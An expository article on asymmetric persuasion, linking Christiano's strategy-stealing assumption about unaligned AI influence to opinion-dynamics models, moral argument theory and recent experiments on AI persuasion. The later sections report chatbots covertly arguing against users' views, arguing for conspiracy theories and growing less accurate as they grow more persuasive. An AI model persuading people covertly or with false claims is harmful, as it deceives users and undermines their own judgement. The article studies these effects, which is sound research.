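# Asymmetric persuasion: when some values spread more easily than others

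## How uneven persuasion breaks the strategy-stealing assumption

Persuasion is asymmetric when it is easier to talk people into some values than others, whoever does the talking. The term comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which lists persuasion sixth among eleven ways a group could lose its share of influence over the long-run future. If some values spread more easily, their holders gain influence by persuading people in a way that holders of other values cannot match. The strength of persuasion is separate from whether it favours one side, and neither shows whether the favoured side is right.

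### Why a majority should keep its share

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from theirs, controls 1%. Christiano offers a symmetry argument for hoping that the AI's single-mindedness won't win it far more than 1% of the future. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then nothing distinguishes the hundred parties. Each should therefore expect a hundredth of the total, so the humans together keep 99%.

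The mathematics is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the result. The game is symmetric if rearranging the players' actions among them rearranges their shares in the same way. Taylor proved that in such a game a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is, provided it knows the other players' policy. The proof splits the large coalition into k − 1 smaller ones, each the size of the opposing coalition, and has each draw its actions independently from the opponents' policy. By symmetry they all expect the same share as the opponents, who therefore get at most 1/k. The argument about the 99 groups is the case k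 = 100. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half the prize, so no stronger guarantee holds in general.

Taylor saw a gap between the game and the world, where the best way to gain resources depends on a person's circumstances. Taking "the same action" as a rival therefore has to mean using the same method to turn circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that method from the rival's conduct. Christiano bridges this gap with the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart that wins about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that its holder can decide how to use later, such as money or control of resources. The flexibility matters because humans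 do not yet know what they want in the long run.

"Stealing" is a game theory term here and doesn't require spying on the rival and imitating it. When Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, pressed Christiano on this in the comments, Christiano replied that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy.

The assumption looks fairly safe when the goal is to make money. An AI working for humans can use the same methods as an AI whose only goal is paperclips, and give the proceeds to humans. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might prefer to collaborate with people who share her values, which works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. Christiano also imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that help one set of values in particular. The other side has no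 equivalent, and its remedy, if any, is to keep open the option of setting up a different parliament.

### Persuasion as a strategy that others cannot copy

Persuasion is like that parliament, with human psychology in place of the rules. In Christiano's example, people are easier to convince of a simple ideology, "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of more complex and subtle values. Holders of the simple ideology can then gain followers by arguing for it. Holders of the subtle values can argue with as much money and skill, but they will win fewer people for the same effort. Copying the search procedure does not help them much either, because even the best possible case for the subtle values may convince fewer people.

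In Taylor's terms, the total to be won is still fixed, since a person who adopts one value gives up another. But the contest is no longer symmetric, because if the two camps swapped sizes and tactics, their results would not swap too.

This failure can happen without humans as a group losing any resources. If half of them adopt the complexity ideology, humans still own 99% of the world's resources. Wei Dai complained under the essay that people use "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims, a narrow one about capturing flexible influence and a stronger one that capturing it also leads to an acceptable outcome. The difference matters for persuasion, where influence has to be counted by the values it serves because counting it by owner would show no change.

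Christiano distinguishes asymmetric persuasion from another entry on his list, "persuasion as fragility". If an AI takes its goals from "whatever Paul wants", an adversary can redirect it by changing Paul's mind, without defeating the AI or killing Paul. Paul would be vulnerable in this way even if his values were as easy to argue for as anyone's. He could protect himself by talking with people only under tightly controlled conditions, though many would find that too great a sacrifice. Christiano ranks asymmetric persuasion above fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that he was unsure how the world would reach a point where humans have solved alignment, hold 99% of resources and still face unaligned AIs. His doubt does not apply to uneven persuasion among humans, which does not require that scenario.

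Value drift over generations more closely resembles uneven persuasion. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future has no clear way to act on them, since the people who inherit the world will have grown up with other values. This can happen without any argument. Christiano calls it the most obvious way in which strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he worries about it perhaps ten times less than about other kinds of value drift, partly because his own values exist only as a result of earlier generations being replaced by later ones. He is somewhat tolerant of persuasion too, but he endorses only certain kinds of argument and deliberation. He credits Wei Dai with emphasising the problem.

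In a later comment, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the eleven failures by three causes: flexible influence is easier to gather for some goals than others, real conflicts are not zero-sum, though Taylor's argument requires them to be, and humans want things besides long-run influence. He listed asymmetric persuasion under the first cause, because values that are easy to argue for are an advantage wherever people affect the outcome, and under the third, because people want to stay in touch with the rest of the world and won't simply stop listening.

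### An illustration in numbers

How much could a modest difference in persuadability do? The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing about real values. A share p of the population holds value A, and everyone else holds value B. Once a year each person hears one randomly chosen person speak up for his or her value. A B-holder who hears an A-holder converts with chance a = 0.08, and an A-holder who hears a B-holder converts with chance b = 0.03. Over the year A gains p(1 − p)a and loses p(1 − p)b, so its share changes by

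p(1 − p)(a − b).

In a population of a million with 10,000 A-holders, A gains 792 people in the first year and loses 297. B's majority doesn't help it, because although B-holders make 99% of the speeches, 99% of those speeches reach people who already agree. In total, B-holders hear A-holders as often as A-holders hear B-holders, so A's net gain comes entirely from the difference in the chances of conversion.

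The growth is easiest to follow in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which rise by about a − b = 0.05 a year whatever p is. If A starts with 1% of the population, it has only a little over 4% after 30 years, but it reaches half after about 92 years and 99% after about 184. If A starts with 0.1% instead, it reaches each of these shares only about 46 years later.

When a equals b, the drift disappears. This case is known as the voter model, in which people copy the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. According to *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020), the chance that everyone ends up with a given opinion equals the fraction who held it at the start. A value held by 1% of people has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone, so its expected share stays at 1% and the majority's stays at 99%, as in Taylor's theorem.

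With a bias, if conversions in the illustration happen one at a time, a single A-holder in a very large population has a chance of about 1 − b/a, or 63%, of eventually bringing everyone round to A. Ten A-holders have a chance above 99.99%. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* proves that a bias also speeds up consensus, because the average time to reach it grows only with the logarithm of the population, rather than in proportion to the population as it does without a bias. *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) uses the biased voter model to describe a genetic type that is fitter than its rival, or a new idea that is more attractive than the current one. Researchers who study cultural evolution call this content bias. In Mesoudi's *Model 3*, a tutorial simulation, it means that people are more likely to copy one trait than another because of the trait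 itself, regardless of who displays it.

B-holders can keep their numbers steady by speaking up more often. If each of them does so a/b times as often as each A-holder, here about 2.7 times, gains and losses cancel. So how fast A spreads depends on the difference between a and b, while the effort needed to stop it depends on their ratio, and one can be high while the other is low.

| Chance a (B-holder converts to A) | Chance b (A-holder converts to B) | Years for A to go from 1% to half | Effort per B-holder to hold level |
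|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 92 | 2.7 times |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 92 | 6 times |
| 0.16 | 0.06 | 46 | 2.7 times |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | no drift | equal |

The second row describes a value that attracts people less but hardly ever loses them. It spreads as fast as the value in the first row and is much harder to resist. In the third row both chances are doubled, as might happen if a new technology made every persuader twice as effective. Neither side gains a new advantage, but A spreads twice as fast. An equal increase in everyone's persuasive power therefore changes any contest that was not already even.

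Whether A deserves to spread does not enter the formula. A could be opposition to slavery.

### When the starting share decides the outcome

So far the starting share has mostly affected the timetable. That changes once people lean towards whatever most others believe. Mesoudi's *Model 5* gives the standard contrast: if 70% of a population have some trait, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 0.7, and a conformist with a higher probability than that. Write s for the persuasion advantage a − b and c for the strength of the pull towards the majority, and let A's share change each year by

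p(1 − p)[s + c(2p − 1)].

The term 2p − 1 is negative while A is in the minority, so conformity works against it. With s = 0.05 and c = 0.10, the bracket is zero at p = 25%. A takes over if it starts above that share and dies out if it starts below. A value that starts at 1% now shrinks almost as fast as it grew before, even though it is just as persuasive from person to person. In a population like this one, the more persuasive value therefore does not win from every starting point.

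That offers limited reassurance, because the threshold is half of 1 − s/c, so it falls as the persuasion advantage rises and disappears once s reaches c. Doubling both a and b, as in the third row of the table, would eliminate the threshold here if the technology left conformity unchanged, though A would then grow very slowly from 1%. The formula also assumes that everyone hears a random sample of everyone else, but real people mostly hear their own circle. If A-holders gather in one town, they need to make up only a quarter of its population to start winning it over. *Biased-voter model* (2022) cites earlier studies of majority-following populations in which a minority's opinion could prevail over a larger group's because the minority had stronger or more numerous internal ties.

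People who never convert, whom the literature calls zealots, can also limit A's spread. *Biased-voter model* uses the word for agents who favour a fixed opinion or hold it inflexibly. If 10% of the population are B-holders whom no argument will move, and conformity is again left out, A levels off at 84%. It falls short of the 90% who are open to it because the zealots keep winning some A-holders back to B. B-zealots would have to make up 62.5% of the population to stop A from growing at all. A-holders can be zealots too, and a small core of them would keep A alive below the 25% threshold until conditions improved.

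## What makes one value easier to spread than another

The conversion model does not explain why one value wins more converts than another. One possible reason is that people repeat some ideas more readily than others. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture consists of units, which he called memes, that vary, compete and survive much as genes do. A meme lasts if people keep passing it on, even if it is false or does them no good. One of his examples is a chain letter that threatens doom to anyone who doesn't send it on. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) contrasts this picture with the "marketplace of ideas" of the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which ideas compete on their truth.

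### Copying and rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy genes. They pick up fragments of what someone said and rebuild the idea using what they already know. Someone who glimpses a slightly crooked five-pointed star and draws it from memory will probably draw a regular one, because she recognises a star. Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that a chain of very similar versions, each causing the next, therefore need not be a case of inheritance. Calling the similarity copying does not explain it. Scott-Phillips reports that most researchers on cultural evolution accept that people rebuild ideas but leave this out of their models, while Sperber's school considers it fundamental.

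The objection weakens the analogy with genes, but persuasion can still be uneven, because people can rebuild values in one direction more often than in the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in each round of retelling 5% of those who hear a subtle value come away with a simpler one, while only 1% of those who hear the simple value come away with the subtle one. The simple value's share then rises towards five-sixths of the population from any lower starting point. If it starts at zero, it reaches half after about 15 rounds, without anyone having argued for it. In practice the two views lead to similar lists of what helps an idea spread. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) treat "content biases" and the "factors of attraction" of Sperber's school as the same thing, and include emotion and fit with stereotypes among them.

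Heath and colleagues tested whether people prefer to pass on disgusting stories. They wrote more and less disgusting versions of a random sample of urban legends and asked people which they would pass on. People preferred the most disgusting versions. Because the versions came from the same legends, this preference cannot simply reflect a liking for some plots over others. In another study, people were more willing to pass on disgusting stories even after the researchers controlled for factors such as truth. Legends with more disgusting motifs, such as eating something contaminated, also appeared more widely on urban legend websites.

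False stories can spread widely this way. Heath and colleagues cite a 1985 poll in which 60% of American parents worried that their children might be harmed by booby-trapped Halloween candy. The sociologist Joel Best reviewed every incident reported since 1958 and found that a large majority were hoaxes and a few involved minor cuts.

Not every test of content bias has found an effect. *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) found no significant difference in which kinds of legend 30 young adults chose to read or to pass on, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Legends are also weak evidence about how values spread, since people can repeat a story without changing their minds.

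### The moral argument theory

The best-developed account of why moral views spread unevenly is the moral argument theory of Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling. Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, asked what happens when one group responds to more kinds of argument than another. In their model the whole population can drift towards the group with the narrower set of values. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, state the theory as four assumptions:

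1. In daily life people take part in moral discussions or listen to them, and so meet arguments for different opinions.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to liberals and conservatives alike. Other kinds, such as arguments about purity, loyalty and authority, matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People agree on which kinds of argument can justify which opinion, so on any issue one side is easier to justify by the kinds that everyone accepts. That side has the argument advantage.
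4. An argument is more likely to change a person's mind if it is of a kind that matters to that person's moral judgements.

"Liberal" and "conservative" have their American meanings here. Psychologists call the widely accepted arguments "individualizing", because they concern what happens to individuals, and the others "binding", because they concern the group and its order. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports that many people hardly value binding arguments and that almost nobody values them above individualizing ones.

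*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations, which amount to the conversion model with two kinds of listener. Suppose liberals and conservatives each make up half the population, and half of each group holds the advantaged opinion. In each round, everyone hears one randomly chosen person argue. A listener who disagrees with the speaker has a 10% chance of converting, but for a liberal who holds the advantaged opinion the chance is only 6%. In the first round, 2.5% of liberals adopt the advantaged opinion and 1.5% drop it, so their support rises to 51%. Among conservatives, 2.5% switch each way, so support stays at 50%.

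In the second round conservatives hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often than its rival, because more liberals now hold it. Their support changes by

0.1 × q(l − c),

where q is the liberal share of the population and l and c are the levels of support among liberals and conservatives. At first this is only 0.05 percentage points a round, but it stays positive for as long as conservatives lag behind.

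The drift starts because liberals who hold the advantaged opinion are hard to win back. In this respect, the opinion resembles the value in the earlier table that hardly ever loses a convert. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*, attribute the drift to "liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments". Conservatives, who listen to every kind, move toward the same opinion later.

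To measure the argument advantage, researchers show people a moral question and ask which kinds of argument could support "yes" and which could support "no", whatever their own answer. For each person,

argument advantage of "yes" = (kinds that fit "yes") / 4 − (kinds that fit "no") / 4,

counting only harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If someone thinks that fairness and harm arguments can justify "yes" and that a liberty argument can justify "no", the advantage of "yes" is ½ − ¼ = 0.25. The score for an issue is the average over everyone who rated it. It could run from −1 to 1, but on 27 issues from a long-running US election survey Eriksson and colleagues found scores only between −0.24 and 0.28. Scores from liberal and conservative raters correlated at 0.92, so the measure doesn't merely record which side the raters were on.

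### Which arguments move whom

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether binding arguments and arguments from care and fairness persuade different people. They asked 375 Americans how far they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Some positions appeal more to the right, such as banning pornography and maintaining military funding, and others more to the left, such as universal healthcare and same-sex marriage. About a week later, the participants rated the positions again. About a third, chosen at random, saw no arguments, another third read a binding argument for each position, and the rest read an argument from care and fairness for each. For same-sex marriage, the binding argument was that a stable society needs stable relationships, and the fairness argument was that refusing marriage to gay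 couples is discrimination.

| Average change in agreement, in points | No argument | Binding argument | Care and fairness argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives by about nine points compared with no argument. Binding arguments moved conservatives by eight points and had no reliable effect on liberals. Strimling calls this difference a "built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. The piece leaves open whether opinion tilts towards better views.

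These were immediate reactions to a few sentences, and nobody checked whether they lasted. The averages also leave out that on three of the nine positions, binding arguments moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, which the theory does not predict. Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results. The small size of the effects is less of a problem. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* that a trend can appear even if people change their minds only occasionally, as long as they do so more often in one direction.

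### Argument advantage and opinion polls

The theory predicts that opinions gain ground at a speed proportional to their argument advantage. Strimling and three colleagues tested this against more than 40 years of US polling on 74 moral issues, according to Stockholm University. Jansson and Strimling report that individualizing arguments explained over half of the variation in how fast opinions changed, while binding arguments explained little. The researchers, quoted in Nautilus, say this is why support grew faster for gay rights and racial equality than for abortion rights or suicide, where considerations of harm and fairness are less clear-cut.

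Strimling and colleagues then extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. In one set of surveys, covering 10 issues in 50 societies, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87. Leaving out homosexuality, the issue with the fastest change, lowers it only to about 0.83. The correlation was 0.54 in a second set, covering 15 issues in 14 societies, and 0.63 across all the data.

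The prediction failed worst for equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support despite having one of the largest argument advantages. The researchers suggest that rising migration gave people concerns that moral arguments do not capture. Acceptance of parents beating their children also rose slightly across 35 countries, although the individualizing arguments weigh against it. With 94 societies included, the evidence is much less concentrated on the US and Britain than it used to be, but people in only two countries, the US and Greece, rated the arguments, and poorer parts of the world have less survey data.

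All these are correlations, and the ratings of arguments come from the end of the period they are supposed to explain. People who have watched a view win may have become better at thinking of fairness arguments for it. Forecasts avoid this timing problem. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast support for 102 opinions up to 2030. They assumed that the log odds of support rise by a constant amount each year, as in the conversion model, and estimated that amount at 0.24 times the argument advantage. For an opinion with an advantage of 0.2, the log odds would rise by about 0.048 a year, close to the 0.05 invented for the earlier illustration, and support would grow from 50% to 62% in a decade.

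The new data that arrived in 2021 covered 60 of the opinions. The forecasts had the direction right for 68% of them, compared with 60% for a simple extension of past trends and 50% for guessing, but explained only 13% of the variation in the changes. Leaving out 14 opinions on subjects such as race, policing and extremist speech raises the 68% to 76% and the 13% to 39%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol may have shifted those opinions, but the researchers had not planned to exclude them. The survey had also switched from in-person interviews to the web, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The forecasts did better than chance in these difficult conditions, but they don't show that argument advantage is the main cause of opinion change over a few years.

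If discussion drives the drift, liberals who talk about politics more should have drifted further. Eriksson and colleagues found this in two large US surveys. Liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often had 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion, and the link was stronger for opinions with a larger advantage. Among conservatives, one survey showed no link, and the other showed about 6% lower odds with more frequent discussion.

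The theory can accommodate the conservative results, because conservatives in the model shift their views only through contact with liberals, and talkative conservatives may mostly talk to each other. Alternatively, frequent talkers may hold views more typical of their own side. That would fit the second survey, but it doesn't explain why the pattern is so much weaker among conservatives. Neither survey followed people over time, so something else associated with talking about politics could have caused the liberal result.

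Jansson and Strimling consider the changes in opinion too fast to be explained by older people dying and younger ones with different views replacing them, which could happen without much persuasion. Data on same-sex marriage supports their view. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support among US adults rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Somewhat under half of the adults in 2022 had not yet been adults in 1996. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage and nobody else had changed their mind, support would have reached only about 60%.

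Rising wealth is harder to rule out as an explanation. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies grow richer, people worry less about security and care more about self-expression and individual rights. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, on Overcoming Bias, that modern people mistake their wealth for high status and act accordingly, which would help explain declining violence and widening moral circles. On either account, values could spread without anyone winning an argument. Strimling and colleagues reply that nobody has used modernisation to explain why some opinions move faster than others, which counts in their favour. Still, the two explanations overlap, because prosperity may increase the number of people who are moved only by individualizing arguments, and argument advantage would then determine which opinions benefit.

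### The reversal on same-sex marriage

From 1996 to 2022, the log odds of support for same-sex marriage rose by about 0.07 a year, the rate the forecasting formula gives for an argument advantage of 0.3. At that pace, support would have reached about 77% by 2026, but Gallup measured 65% in May of that year. Since 2022, the log odds have fallen about as fast as they rose before. Over the same four years, the share of adults who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 62%. The share who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38%.

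Most of the fall happened among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage went from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Independents fell by six points, to 67%, and Democrats stayed at 87%. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's model, in which conservative support keeps rising for as long as it is below liberal support. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) argues that support follows an S-shaped curve in both camps but rises later among conservatives, so the gap first widens and then narrows. The sociologists Baldassarri and Park, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about polarization* (2019), had described the same pattern between the parties.

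With Democratic support for marriage equality close to 90%, the theory implies that the gap between the parties should be closing by now. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) cites Gallup figures showing support among 54% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans in 2004, a gap of 32 points. The gap was also 32 points in 2022, but by 2026 it was 50. Some of this increase may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican, but the theory gives no reason to expect a jump of that size.

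Less contact with liberals would not be enough to cause the decline in conservatives' support. In the model, if conservatives stopped talking to liberals altogether, their support would level off rather than fall. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, and people may have been following their party. In their forecasting paper, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson expect political events and statements by leaders to move opinion for a limited time, but they expect argument advantage to outweigh these effects eventually because it acts constantly.

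The long-run trend still fits the theory, since even Republican support is 15 points higher than in 2004. But unless the theory limits how long such interruptions can last, hardly any poll could count against it. The published forecasts for 2028 and 2030 will be a fairer test. A value with an argument advantage can evidently lose support for several years.

### Widely accepted reasons and simple values

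Under the moral argument theory, values have an advantage if people can defend them with widely accepted reasons, whereas Christiano's example concerned simple values. "Maximize the complexity of the universe" is simple, but it is hard to see what argument from harm, fairness or liberty would support it, and harm counts against it if a more complex universe contains more suffering. Under the theory, it would probably start at a disadvantage to ordinary human morality, however complicated that morality is.

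People who value complexity could not make that value spread by being closed-minded. Liberals in the model gain ground because the arguments that move them also move everyone else. Someone who responded only to arguments about complexity would be very hard to convert, but would also convert hardly anyone, unless other people came to care about complexity too.

Simplicity might also help a value spread if people who half-remember a subtle value tend to rebuild it as a simpler one. This could happen even when the subtle value has better arguments, so simplicity and argument quality would have opposing effects. Polls and ratings of arguments cannot show which effect is stronger. Finding out would take an experiment that varied how simple a value is while keeping its justification equally acceptable, then measured how many people adopted it and in what form they passed it on.

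## What AI persuaders change, and which side they help

In the conversion model, if we ignore conformity, a persuader that helps every side equally only speeds up change. To alter which value wins, an AI has to help one side more than the other. An experiment in which the AI always argues for the same side of an issue can therefore measure how persuasive it is, but not whether it is more persuasive for one side than the other. To measure that, researchers need to have the AI argue for each side and compare how far people move.

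### How strong AI persuasion is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

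The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI, the debaters still trailed it by about four points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. A camp that had such an AI to itself would gain a great deal, but its rivals could catch up by getting one too. They may have trouble getting an equally good one, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found, in a study of 19,145 people, that some developers' models persuade better than others.

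An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to the listener had less effect. The most successful prompts asked for dense information. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that models were more persuasive when they included more facts in their answers.

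Some of these claims were false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One explanation, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that a persuader who needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

*Just the Facts* (2026) directly tested how much facts matter when an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Without facts, the AI reduced belief by 3.8 points, compared with 9 to 14 points in three other versions of the conversation. In one of those three, participants were told that the AI would try to persuade them, and this did not detectably weaken the effect.

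### Outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to sit through an argument. Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) instead followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

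Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

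The arguments still persuaded people who heard them out. The stealth chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise and then hide its purpose, and the experiment does not show which limited it more. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade.

Simon argues that making a persuasive case is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is not large enough to transform a campaign.

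In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found little sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's, the campaign would have changed about four answers per thousand voters texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted, despite doing about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

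Even a weak persuasive effect could matter over decades if it always favored the same side. Kalla's experiment cannot show whether AI persuasion does this, because the stealth chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held.

### True and false claims

Which side AI persuaders help is easiest to study on questions of fact, where researchers can check which side is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the AI that argued against them was nearly always on the right side. The table gives the change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models allowed to lie.

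| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A truth advantage, meaning that an argument persuades better when its conclusion is true, would show up as larger numbers in the right-hand column. Neither version of GPT-4o showed a significant difference, and the direction of the difference varied among the three newer models. In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than those against them.

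Truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the same experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False beliefs were also easy to undo. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below where it had started, though this helps only if someone provides the correction.

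Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by at most 9 points with any model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe. This could slow the spread of false ideas considerably, because in the conversion model people convert others to an idea only by speaking up. But nobody posted anything, and the participants were all undecided, not committed believers.

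In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with a single right answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was an AI. On the last question it always disagreed with the student, who had been unsure of the answer. The AI persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right. The difference was not significant, so this test, which the researchers had committed to in advance, found no truth advantage.

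An exploratory comparison pointed the other way. On the first question, where students were usually very confident and knew nothing about the AI's record, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, but this difference was not significant either. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report a truth advantage only among people who were already very confident. People who are confidently right may have reasons to check the AI's argument against, which unsure people mostly lack. But the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so something else about the people or the questions could explain the pattern.

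Participants learned to distrust a consistently wrong AI only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. People rarely get such feedback in disputes about values.

### Moral and political values

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

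Both kinds of argument shifted people's ratings. Among the 26 people used to compare the two directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. The changes after the first day were not significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over time.

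The larger shift towards strictness does not show that strictness is easier to argue for, because the chatbot argued the two sides about different acts and from different starting points. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which would look like successful persuasion in both directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but their neutral conversations are a poor check on it because the ratings there started near the middle of the scale. A sample this small supports the conclusion that a short conversation can shift judgements of particular acts in either direction for at least two weeks, but it is not enough to show which direction is easier.

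*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether some values persuade people more easily than others. In the experiment, 616 people rated feminism on a scale from −5, "not far enough", to 5, "too far", and some of them discussed it aloud with an AI. Compared with the control group, an AI that argued "not far enough" moved opinion 0.96 points in its direction, while one that argued "too far" moved it 0.38 points. The published analysis does not compare these two effects, but the standard errors imply that the gap between them is at least twice its own standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

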